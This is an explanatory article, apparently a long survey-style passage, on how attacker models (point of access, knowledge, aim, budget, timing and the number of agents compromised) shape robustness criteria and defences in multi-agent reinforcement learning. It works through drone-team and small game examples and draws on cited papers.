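# How attacker models shape robustness methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning

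## What is an attacker model in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

An attacker model is a statement of what someone who wants a system to fail can do. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system consists of several agents that learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is any program that takes in observations and picks actions, such as the controller of a robot, a car or a video game character. Engineers study the method for traffic lights, automated driving and drones, among other uses. A claim that such a system will withstand attacks means little without an attacker model. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) uses the other common name, threat model, and defines it as the assumptions made about the attacker, particularly about what information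 the attacker has.

### A team of five drones

Suppose five drones are photographing a flooded town. At every step, each drone chooses a heading and a speed. Its policy is the rule it uses to make that choice from what it has observed so far. The team earns one point for each newly photographed block and loses fifty points for each collision. The return is the sum of these rewards over a whole flight. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

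Two formal models describe such a situation. The more general one is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) defines it as a set of agents, the possible states of the environment, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at once. A drone can therefore repeat a manoeuvre in the same spot and get a different result because a neighbour turned.

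The Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process) is the model for pure cooperation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes it as modelling a team that shares one reward, where each agent receives only its own observations. Each policy maps one agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. These problems are hard to solve even without interference. By Amato's rough count, an agent with $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ possible observations and $H$ steps has $|A|^{|O|^H}$ possible policies. With two actions, two observations and three steps, each drone has 256 possible policies, and the team of five has about a trillion combinations.

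A plain Dec-POMDP also cannot represent an attacker. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on trained agents and defences against them, that when all agents receive the same reward, none has an incentive to make the team fail. A Markov game gives each agent its own reward, so it can include a saboteur that flies or sends messages. Modelling falsified sensor readings requires an additional function that alters an observation before it reaches the agent. Standen and colleagues found that the literature on attacks most often used the ordinary single-agent model, which contains no attacker, so readers have to look for the assumptions about the attacker in the surrounding text.

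### Learning together, flying apart

The drones will fly using their own sensors, but their designers can train them with much more information. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, calls it the dominant coordination model in the field and lists multi-drone systems among its uses. Training typically takes place in a simulator, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, and there the learning algorithm can read every drone's true position and action.

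A common version pairs five actors with a critic. The actors are policies that each take only their own drone's observations as input. The critic is a network that estimates how much return the team can still expect, and it may use everything in the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, explains that this is legitimate because the critic only helps train the actors and plays no part in execution. Amato says that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined the method. He treats any information that the agents lack once they act on their own as central.

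The difference between training and deployment matters a great deal for a defender, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) include it in their attacker model in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. During training, their defender may use the global state and all agents' information. During deployment, each agent has only its partial observations, does not know which of the others is hostile, and keeps a fixed policy while the attack runs. For example, a simulator can label drone 4 as the saboteur and let the critic learn from the label, but in the air drone 2 has to infer this from how drone 4 flies, or cope without knowing.

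An attacker can have more information than a team member with a partial view. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker has access to the global state during the attack.

### The six parts of an attacker model

An attacker model must specify where the attacker enters the system, what it knows and wants, how much and when it can interfere, and how many agents it affects.

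The first part of an attacker model is the point of access, because the other parts depend on it. An attacker may alter what an agent observes, the messages between agents, the actions an agent carries out, the environment around the team, or the data from which the team learns. Standen and colleagues distinguish existing messages that the attacker intercepts and changes from new ones that the attacker writes. They expect new messages to be easier to send but also easier to defend against, since an altered message still arrives from a trusted teammate. The categories overlap in some systems, where a message is part of the receiver's observation and sending one is an action.

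Attacker models differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim, from everything to nothing. A white-box attacker knows the victim's policy network, while a black-box attacker has only the inputs or the visible behaviour to work with. Papers use these labels loosely. For Andam and colleagues, white-box access means knowing the learning algorithm and the network's architecture and weights. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes the training data. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the term to an attacker with access to the global state and the victims' algorithms. Two papers that both report robustness to white-box attacks may therefore have tested against attackers with different knowledge.

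Few real attackers will have the network's weights, but according to NIST, testing against one who does probes the worst case. NIST also notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested only against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke them. Keeping the weights secret also gives little protection. Across 22 cooperative tasks, Andam and colleagues compared an attacker who could read only the agents' observations with one who had also recorded their actions and trained an imitation of the policy. In several tasks, the less informed attacker did as much damage or more.

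The attacker's aim is often to lower the team's return. Standen and colleagues also list attacks that try to force an agent to take a particular action, steer it towards a particular state, or just change its behaviour in some way. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* wants to raise a safety cost while keeping the reward about the same, so that nobody notices. For the drones, that could mean many more near misses while they still photograph the usual number of blocks.

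The budget limits how much the attacker can interfere. For observations, it is usually a bound $\epsilon$ on the largest change to any single entry, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ for a perturbation $\delta$. If an altimeter reports 0 to 100 metres on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\epsilon = 0.05$ lets the attacker shift the reading by five metres. Whether that shift can cause a collision depends on how many drones the attacker can reach. If the drones fly in layers eight metres apart, a single drone that drifts five metres because of a false reading still clears its neighbour by three. If two neighbouring drones both get false readings and drift towards each other, their combined error is ten metres and their layers cross. Many papers therefore set a separate budget for the number of compromised agents, usually written $m$.

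An attacker model specifies when the attacker may interfere. This can be during training or after deployment, and after deployment it can be at every step or only at chosen moments. Early attacks on single agents altered every observation, according to Standen and colleagues, while later work found that attacking fewer steps was enough. In Li and colleagues' model, the attacker picks a victim at the start of an episode and cannot switch to another until the episode ends.

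The table fills in all six parts for four attackers of the drone team. The details are invented.

| | Spoofer | Saboteur | Rival drone | Data poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of access | Observations: altitude readings | Actions of a team member | Environment: ordinary flight in the same airspace | Training data: recorded rewards |
| Knowledge | Black-box; cannot even read the true altitude | White-box; has a copy of the policy networks | Black-box; watches the team fly | The learning algorithm, but not the finished policy |
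| Aim | Any loss of return | The lowest possible team return | Keep the team away from one warehouse | Make the team skip one district |
| Budget | Five metres per reading | Anything the drone can physically do | Its own speed and battery | 1% of the recorded rewards |
| Timing | Every step within range of a transmitter | The whole flight | Chosen moments in the flight | Before deployment |
| Number of agents affected | Two | One, and the others do not know which | None directly, possibly all | All five |

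A filter that smooths out suspicious altimeter readings may help against the spoofer but does nothing against the saboteur, because every reading is true under that attack. The saboteur is a Byzantine agent, a team member that may act arbitrarily without the others knowing it is compromised.

### The max-min template

Much of the work on robustness starts from one formula, or from a variant of it:

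$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\;J(\pi,\nu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the team's joint policy, $\nu$ is the attacker's strategy, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set of all strategies that the attacker model allows, and $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the team's expected return when it follows $\pi$ against $\nu$. For a given team policy, the inner part finds the attacker strategy that leads to the lowest expected return, which is the policy's worst-case value. The outer part looks for the team policy with the highest worst-case value.

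Suppose a tight search pattern earns 100 points without interference and 20 under the worst spoofing attack, while a looser one earns 80 and 60. The formula selects the tight pattern if $\mathcal{U}$ contains only "no interference", but the looser one if $\mathcal{U}$ also contains the spoofer, even though the drones and the town are the same.

Each part of the attacker model has its place in the formula. The point of access decides where $\nu$ enters the calculation of $J$: it may replace the observation $o_i$ on which drone $i$ acts, the action it carries out, or the probabilities of the next state. Knowledge decides what $\nu$ may take as its input. It is also built into the order of the two operations, because the minimum comes after $\pi$ is fixed, so the attacker gets to respond to this exact policy. The aim is the instruction to minimise $J$. Budget, timing and number of agents together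 draw the boundary of $\mathcal{U}$. For an attack on observations, that boundary might read

$$\|\nu(o_i)-o_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ for } i\in\mathcal{M},\ t\in\mathcal{T}, \qquad |\mathcal{M}|\le m,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the group of compromised drones and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of steps at which the attacker may act. All other observations stay as they are.

The template fits some attackers badly. A data poisoner acts before $\pi$ exists, so the defender has to choose a learning procedure, which then produces the policy from the poisoned data. The template also fits badly when the attacker wants something other than a low return. If the attacker's strategy lies inside $\mathcal{U}$, the worst-case value is still a lower bound on the team's return, but it doesn't limit other kinds of harm. For example, an attacker could cause many more near misses without changing the reward,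 leaving the return well above the bound.

Researchers also change the formula itself. Li and colleagues describe who is hostile by a string $\theta$ with one digit per agent, 0 for loyal and 1 for hostile, and put an average over these strings in front of the minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy of the hostile agents, $V_\theta$ the resulting return and $p(\theta)$ the prior probability of each string. For five drones there are 32 strings, but only six if at most one drone is hostile. Some earlier methods in effect assumed that all the others were hostile, which Li and colleagues consider too conservative, since an attacker is unlikely to control everyone.

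*Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) drops the minimum. Its defender holds a belief $p_A(b \mid s)$ about which action $b$ the opponent will take in state $s$ and maximises the expected return under that belief. The defender then doesn't have to prepare for attackers it will never face, but it depends on the belief being accurate. In one of the paper's repeated games, an opponent that learned and adapted exploited a defender that treated it as non-strategic. A defender that reasoned one level further beat the same opponent.

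The formula also favours the attacker. Li and colleagues prove that a most harmful attacker exists against any fixed team, because the team's fixed policies become part of the attacker's environment and leave it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker only has to find one good response to those policies, while the defender has to coordinate five policies with partial views. Being predictable can also hurt the team. Without an attacker, a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. Li and colleagues show that with an attacker, an equilibrium without randomness may not exist, so the best defence may have to randomise.

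### What several agents change

Much of this would apply to a single drone with a single enemy. A team adds at least two complications.

An attack on one agent can also disrupt its teammates. A drone that swerves after a false reading changes what its neighbours see, and they react to its unexpected position even though they see it accurately. Standen and colleagues expected such cascades, but in 2023 they still listed measuring the effect as an open research problem. Andam and colleagues describe a related weakness, which is that cooperation depends on agents having a consistent picture of the world. In the combat game StarCraft, a standard test bed, units win by concentrating their fire on the weakest enemy, but small perturbations can make each unit mistake a different enemy for the weakest. Each altered observation may stay within its perturbation budget and look plausible on its own,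 so a check that examines one agent at a time can miss the harmful disagreement between them. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that a trustworthy team needs reliable interaction between its members as well as reliable individual policies.

The other complication is that an attacker can do harm simply by taking part. The rival drone breaks into nothing and flies only where it is allowed to, but the team's reactions to it cause the harm. Standen and colleagues judged this kind of attack the most feasible of those they surveyed, but also the most difficult and the least effective. Li and colleagues, who study hostile control of a teammate's actions, call adversarial policies practical, destructive and hard to counter. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a rival outside the team can only influence it from a distance, whereas a saboteur occupies a place in the formation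 that the other four drones rely on. Standen and colleagues also offered their ranking as an opinion and asked for experiments to measure how much harm each point of access allows.

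## How does the attacker model decide what counts as safe?

A team policy's return depends on the attacker's strategy, so a designer needs a rule for deciding from the possible returns whether the policy is safe. Researchers use at least five such rules: the return without attack, the worst-case value, ex ante robustness, ex interim robustness and regret. These rules can favour different policies for the same team, as a small game shows.

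Two drones, A and B, photograph a block together. A can either Rely on B to cover B's half or Guard, which means keeping its distance and photographing part of B's half as well. B either helps or sabotages. The team scores as follows.

| | B helps | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A Relies | 10 | 0 |
| A Guards | 6 | 4 |

The designer chooses A's policy. B may be a Byzantine agent, in which case it knows that policy and tries to minimize the score. In a single round, a Byzantine B sabotages, because that lowers the score whatever A does.

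### Safety with and without the odds

The return without attack is what the team can expect when the attacker does nothing. If $\nu_0$ stands for that idle attacker and $r_t$ for the team's reward at step $t$, it is

$$J(\pi,\nu_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Ordinary cooperative training maximises this number, which here is 10 for Rely and 6 for guarding. The number doesn't measure robustness, but it does show how much a defence lowers the team's score when nobody attacks. Here, guarding loses the team four points in each such round.

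The worst-case value is the inner part of the max-min formula:

$$W(\pi)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,\nu).$$

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) calls the payoff that the team is guaranteed against a saboteur the security value. It is 0 if A chooses Rely and 4 if A chooses Guard, so this standard favours Guard. Mixing the two doesn't help, because if A Relies with probability $q$, a saboteur holds the team to $4-4q$, which is highest when $q$ is zero.

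That calculation doesn't use the probability of an attack, so the answer is Guard whether half of all drones are compromised or one in a million. A designer who doesn't know how likely an attack is can still use the standard, and gets a guaranteed minimum return against every attacker in $\mathcal{U}$. But a single far-fetched attacker in $\mathcal{U}$ can determine the whole policy, and adding attackers can never raise the guaranteed minimum.

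Ex ante robustness brings the odds back in. It is the average over possible saboteurs in Li and colleagues' formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big].$$

Let $p$ be the probability that B is compromised. Rely is worth $10(1-p)$ on average, and Guard is worth $6(1-p)+4p$, or $6-2p$. The two are equal at $p=0.5$. Rely is better below that. At $p=0.1$, for example, Rely averages 9 and Guard averages 5.8.

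The safe choice now depends on $p$. For equipment that breaks down on its own, maintenance records may supply a decent estimate. With a deliberate attacker, $p$ is harder to estimate because it may change in response to the policy. If A is known to Rely on B whenever $p$ is below one half, B becomes a more attractive drone to hijack. This problem arises in the attacker model of Li and colleagues, which lets the attacker pick the victim at the start of an episode but treats the victim in its formula as a random draw from $p(\theta)$. An attacker with a free choice would pick the most damaging victim, and the designer would again have to use the worst-case value.

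### Learning about B during the flight

Ex interim robustness replaces the prior belief with an updated one. If $H$ is everything an agent has observed and done so far, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big],$$

where Bayes' rule gives the probabilities $p(\theta\mid H)$. Li and colleagues apply both definitions at every point of an episode, which makes the difference between them quite stark. An ex ante agent that started with a 10% suspicion of B still has a 10% suspicion after B has sabotaged it four times.

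Suppose A and B now fly five rounds, with no discounting. B is either loyal or compromised throughout, with a 0.1 probability of being compromised. A sees the score after each round and can tell from it what B did. Here is how three policies do if a compromised B sabotages every round.

| Policy | Loyal B | Compromised B | Average at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rely | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Always Guard | 30 | 20 | 29 |
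| Rely until the first sabotage, then Guard | 50 | 16 | 46.6 |

The adaptive policy has the best average because it keeps the full benefit of a loyal partner and loses only one round to a disloyal one. That lost round also makes it fail the worst-case standard, since it guarantees 16 points against a compromised B, while always Guarding guarantees 20.

In this game, a compromised B does the most damage by sabotaging at once. If it helps for $k$ rounds first, the team earns $10k$ from those rounds, nothing from the sabotaged round, and at least 4 from each of the remaining $4-k$. The total is at least $16+6k$, which grows the longer B waits. But if the fifth round counts ten times as much, B does best to help four times and sabotage at the end, which leaves the team with 40 points. Immediate sabotage would leave it with 52, and a team that always Guarded would be sure of 56. Updating beliefs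 therefore doesn't protect the team against an attacker that behaves well until the highest-stakes round.

Real evidence is also noisier than these scores. Imagine that a loyal B fails in 5% of rounds by accident, while a compromised B always sabotages. After one bad round, Bayes' rule raises A's suspicion from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.05}\approx 0.69.$$

That is enough to make Guarding the better choice, although there is still a 31% chance that A is shunning an honest partner.

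Li and colleagues prove that an ex interim policy does at least as well as an ex ante one against the worst-case attacker, but only as the number of steps goes to infinity. They argue that the agent's belief eventually settles on the truth, and from then on the agent maximises its return against the actual situation. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the first five rounds. It also requires every possible combination of loyal and hostile agents to have a prior probability above zero. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so if the designer rules out a hostile B before the flight, the agent can't later learn that B is hostile. Computing such policies for larger teams takes a special actor-critic algorithm, which belongs with the defences against compromised teammates.

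### How much the team gave up

Regret compares a policy with the best policy that the team could have used against the same attacker:

$$R(\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\nu)-J(\pi,\nu).$$

If B helps, the best A can do is 10, so Rely has a regret of 0 and Guard a regret of 4. If B sabotages, the best is 4, and the two regrets swap places. A designer who wants the largest regret to be as small as possible solves

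$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,\nu).$$

With probability $q$ of Relying, A's regret is $4(1-q)$ against a helpful B and $4q$ against a saboteur. The larger of the two is smallest at $q=0.5$, where both are 2. Under minimax regret, A should therefore toss a coin, which was not the best choice for a single round under any of the other standards. The coin toss earns A an average of 8 points if B helps but only 2 if B sabotages. A designer who cares about the worst-case payoff will find that hard to accept, since Guard guarantees 4.

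*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) defines Bayesian regret as the regret averaged over a prior on attackers. In the single-round game it is $4p$ for Rely and $4(1-p)$ for Guard, and the two cross at $p=0.5$, where the ex ante values also crossed. The crossing points match because, when the attackers' behaviour doesn't depend on the team's policy, the best possible return against each attacker is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. Regret can lead to a different choice of policy only when the designer uses its maximum instead of its average or when the attackers adapt to the team's policy.

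The reason to use regret is that some attackers want something other than a low return, and a faulty agent has no aim. Kazari and Dán point out that a policy built for the worst case can then be far from the best response to the agent's actual behavior. They also derive an upper bound on the loss, assuming that the state is fully observable. Against an arbitrary attacker, the regret of a worst-case policy is at most the ordinary cooperative policy's return without attack minus its return when the compromised agent does as much harm as it can. For A, these returns are 10 and 0, so the bound is 10 points. Guard's regret never exceeds 4, so the bound can be loose.

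The choice of uncertainty set also affects regret differently from worst-case value. In the earlier example with five equal rounds, the policy of Relying until the first sabotage has a regret of 0 against a loyal B and 4 against one that always sabotages. Adding a mild attacker that sabotages in the first round and then helps raises the policy's largest regret from 4 to 20, but leaves its worst-case value at 16. The best reply to this attacker is to Guard once and then Rely, which earns 44 points. The adaptive policy earns only 24 because it spends the last four rounds Guarding against a partner that has become harmless. Designers who use minimax regret therefore have to list weak attackers carefully, although they could ignore them if they used the worst-case value.

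Papers measure regret against different benchmarks, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Sun and Wang define "security regret" as the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the policy's own worst-case value, summed over episodes. By that measure Guard has no regret, even though it gives up 4 points a round with a loyal partner. Rely's regret grows by 4 every episode, even when nobody attacks. A team cannot always learn the size of this gap from its own experience.

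### What the attacker sees before it acts

In the Rely/Guard game, it doesn't matter whether B knows what A is about to do, because sabotage is the most harmful action either way. In most games, though, the most harmful action depends on the team's plan, so what the attacker knows changes both the worst-case value and the kind of policy that achieves it.

Sun and Wang work this out for a team with a central controller in an August 2026 preprint. At each step, the controller announces a planned action for every agent. A fixed group of compromised agents may replace their own planned actions, while the others follow the plan. The controller sees the state of the environment and the reward, but not the actions the compromised agents took. This setting is simpler than the previous section's, in which five drones each decide alone on partial information.

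Take first an insider, an attacker that sees the whole plan before choosing its replacements. For every state $s$ and every plan $a$, it can pick whichever replacement $u$ does the most harm. The best value the team can secure from step $h$ onwards is

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\,\min_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[R+V_{h+1}(S')\,\big|\,s,\,a\oplus u\big],$$

where $a\oplus u$ is the plan with the attacker's replacements in it, $R$ is the reward and $S'$ the next state. The designer sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards. At each step this means finding the worst replacement for each plan and then the plan whose worst replacement hurts least.

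This works because the attacker's choice for one pair of state and plan doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Such a problem is called (s,a)-rectangular, because in a rectangle any horizontal position can go with any vertical position. Sun and Wang prove that the team then has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state and step. Randomising doesn't help the team, because the insider sees which plan came up and responds to that one. The team gets an average of the plans' worst-case values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. If the team's policy depends only on the state and step, an insider that remembers the whole history and randomises does no more damage than a deterministic one without memory.

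The theorem assumes that the attacker has no budget that carries over from one step to the next. If the attacker can replace actions only three times in a flight, replacing one at step 2 leaves fewer replacements for step 8, so its choices are no longer independent. Many attacker models in this literature limit the number of attacked steps, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands.

A blind attacker chooses its replacements without seeing the plan. It may still know the team's policy, including the exact probability of every plan, but it doesn't know which plan the controller has drawn this time. The formula becomes

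$$V_h(s)=\max_{\rho}\,\min_u\,\sum_a \rho(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R+V_{h+1}(S')\,\big|\,s,\,a\oplus u\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a probability distribution over plans. The minimum has moved outside the sum. The attacker has to commit to one replacement, or one random mixture of replacements, that will apply to every plan the controller might have drawn in that state. The problem still splits up by state, which makes it s-rectangular, but within a state the outcomes of the different plans are now tied together.

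A one-step game from Sun and Wang shows how much it can matter whether the attacker sees the honest agent's pick. An honest agent and a compromised agent each pick 0 or 1, and the team scores 1 only if the picks differ. An insider sees the honest agent's pick and copies it, so the team scores 0 whatever its policy. A blind attacker knows the policy but doesn't see the pick. It can still hold the team to 0 if the honest agent always picks the same number, but if the honest agent picks at random with equal probability, the team scores 1 half the time. The value of the game is therefore 0 against the insider and 0.5 against the blind attacker.

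If the blind attacker picks 0, the team scores 0 with plan 0 and 1 with plan 1. If it picks 1, the scores are reversed. The two plans' scores are linked because they add up to 1 for every pick and every mixture of picks. A team that chooses between the plans with equal probability therefore always averages 0.5 against the blind attacker. The insider can make both plans score 0, which no blind choice can do.

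Hiding information can therefore be a defence in its own right. The coin toss is worth half a point if the hijacked drone learns the controller's plan too late to react, but nothing if the controller broadcasts the plan over a radio link that the drone can read. If the drone receives its own command but not the other drones' commands, the value would fall somewhere in between. The label "white-box" doesn't specify which of these cases applies, since an attacker can have a perfect copy of the policy network without knowing the network's next random draw.

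### Why an equilibrium may need randomness

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the two-street game against a blind attacker, no pair of fixed choices, called pure strategies, is an equilibrium. If both sides pick 0, the team would do better by switching to 1. The attacker would then do better by switching to 1 as well, which would send the team back to 0, and the cycle would repeat. The only equilibrium uses random choices, called mixed strategies, with each side tossing a coin. The attacker must randomise too because the team could get the drone past a predictable attacker every time.

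Two results appear to conflict because their attacker models differ in timing. Li and colleagues found that a team facing a Byzantine agent may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, whereas Sun and Wang find that a deterministic policy is enough for the team. In the model of Li and colleagues, hostile and loyal agents act at the same moment, so the attacker can't see the others' current actions. Mixed-strategy equilibria do exist in that model, under both the ex ante and ex interim standards, if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite and the policies don't change over time. A deterministic policy that is optimal against an attacker that sees the team's current actions may therefore be a poor choice against one that doesn't, and a designer who has trained such a policy should find out which kind of attacker the team will face.

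### When the attacker falsifies what the team sees

Randomising does not always ensure that an equilibrium exists. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study a team in which each agent has its own attacker. The attacker knows the true state and shows the agent a false one from a permitted set, while the environment continues from the true state. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, the false states change with the team's policy, because the attackers choose the most harmful ones.

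Han and colleagues prove that, for any fixed team policy, there is a single attack strategy that does the most harm from every starting state. They also prove, using an example with just two agents and two states, that the team may have no single policy with the highest possible worst-case value from every state.

In state 1, the agents earn 1 point if they choose the same action. In state 2, they earn 1 point if they choose different actions. Choosing the same action moves them to the other state, and choosing different actions keeps them where they are. The attackers can make either state look like the other. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

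Without attackers, the agents do best by choosing the same action in state 1 and different actions in state 2, which earns them 100 from either starting state. If attackers make each state look like the other, agents following this policy act wrongly at every step and earn 0. Han and colleagues also consider the reverse policy, in which the agents choose different actions in state 1 and the same action in state 2. This policy already fails when the observations are accurate, so the most harmful attack is to leave them unchanged. A defence tuned to one fixed pattern of false observations would get the two cases the wrong way round.

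Three policies ignore the observations, which leaves the attackers with nothing to exploit. They have the following values.

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | about 50.25 | about 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

A policy that was best from both states would have to earn 100 from state 2 and more than 0 from state 1. The agents earn 100 from state 2 only if they differ at every step there, and they earn more than 0 from state 1 only if they sometimes match in response to something they see. But the attackers can show them the same thing in state 2, where matching loses them points. So no policy, random or deterministic, can be best from both states.

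The same problem arises with equilibria. Han and colleagues look for a combination of policies in which no agent can do better, and no attacker can do more harm, by changing its own policy alone. Such an equilibrium exists for each state taken separately, but one that holds in all states together may not exist, even with mixed strategies. Falsified observations link the states, so the equilibrium for one state can require agents to respond to an observation in a way that the equilibrium for another rules out. This problem doesn't arise in Sun and Wang's model, where the attacker replaces actions and the controller always knows the true state and can solve for each state separately.

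The result depends on details of the attacker model. Han and colleagues mention related work in which an equilibrium exists if the attacker must relabel states one-to-one, so that no two true states look alike. The result also assumes that agents react only to what they currently see. A drone that remembered its position from a second ago could sometimes tell that a reading must be false, and the proof doesn't cover such drones.

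What always exists, if the numbers of states and actions are finite, is a policy that maximises the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states:

$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)\Big],$$

where $\chi$ is the attackers' joint strategy and $s_0$ the starting state. Han and colleagues call it a robust agent policy and show that finding it amounts to solving the max-min problem of the previous section. It exists because it gives up the demand to be best everywhere and lets the likely starting states outweigh the unlikely ones. In the example, a team that always starts in state 2 should always choose different actions, for a guaranteed 100. If the same team ever finds itself starting in state 1, that policy earns it nothing, with or without an attacker.

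## What defences follow when the adversary is the environment?

A team can fail without an attacker if conditions differ from those it trained in. Drones trained in a simulator may meet stronger winds or have weaker batteries over a real town, so a policy that was optimal in the simulator may do badly. One defence is to treat the environment as an opponent, which theorists call nature, that picks the most harmful conditions from a set the designer considers possible. Nature acts through the environment and aims to minimise the team's return, and the size of the set is its budget.

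### Robust Markov games

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) defines a robust Markov game as an ordinary Markov game plus an uncertainty set. The ordinary game, or nominal model, contains the designer's best guess at the transition probabilities and rewards, and the set contains the alternatives that nature may choose. Each agent judges a joint policy by its own worst case over that set. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024), each agent has its own uncertainty set, so two agents may prepare for different changes in the environment. The field calls this distributional robustness because the policy has to perform well under a range of probability distributions.

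A common set uses total-variation distance, which is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of $\rho$, nature may move up to $\rho$ of the probability from good next states to bad ones. If $p$ is the nominal distribution over next states and $V$ gives their values, the worst-case expected value is

$$\mathcal{T}_\rho(p,V)=\min_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V(s').$$

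The robust Bellman equation for agent $i$ at step $h$ puts this in the place of the ordinary expected value:

$$V_{i,h}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot|s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\mathcal{T}_{\rho_i}\big(P_h(\cdot|s,a),V_{i,h+1}\big)\Big].$$

It holds for rectangular sets, in which nature chooses separately for every step, state and joint action.

Suppose the drones can follow either the river or the streets. Both choices give the same immediate reward. Following the river leads with equal probability to a clear view worth 20 points or a grounded team worth 0. Following the streets always leads to a partial view worth 9. Let $\rho$ be 0.2.

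| | Nominal value | Worst case, total variation | Worst case, contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Streets | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

On the river, nature moves 0.2 of the probability from the clear view to the grounded team, which lowers the expected value to 0.3 × 20 = 6. The same shift on the streets lowers it to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the robust choice is the streets. Nature can ground the team on the streets, even though the simulator never does, because a total-variation set includes distributions that give positive probability to next states whose nominal probability is zero.

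The last column uses a contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-\rho$ and nature chooses it otherwise. Nature then has to take its 0.2 of probability from good and bad outcomes alike, so the river is again the better choice. The shape of the set can therefore change the decision even when the radius stays the same.

Robust value iteration applies this calculation backwards from the last step. For a team with one controller and a shared reward, this is the same procedure as against an insider, with nature in the attacker's place. If the agents have different rewards or different sets, the worst-case values of the joint actions become the payoffs of a small game in each state, and the algorithm has to find an equilibrium of that game. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two players with opposed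 rewards, one state and one step, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general algorithm. Such a game is easy to solve without uncertainty, but players who guard against different errors in the reward table no longer have exactly opposite payoffs.

### Robust teams without a controller

In flight, each drone has only its own history of observations. Value factorisation is a common way to train such a team. Agent $i$ learns a score $Q_i$ for each of its actions, and a formula combines the agents' scores into an estimate $Q_{\text{tot}}$ of the team's return. When every agent takes its highest-scoring action, the joint action should have the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. VDN adds the scores. QMIX combines them with a network in which a higher individual score never lowers the total, and QTRAN allows a looser relation, which it enforces with penalty terms.

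Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* that a cooperative team can go wrong if each agent scores its actions by its own worst case. Their example has two agents with two actions each, and two possible environments.

| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
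| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Agent 1's scores for its two actions are 0 and 0.3 in the first environment, and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. Its worst-case score is 0 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so it picks action 2. By the same reasoning, agent 2 picks action 1. Together they guarantee 0.6, although 0.7 was available.

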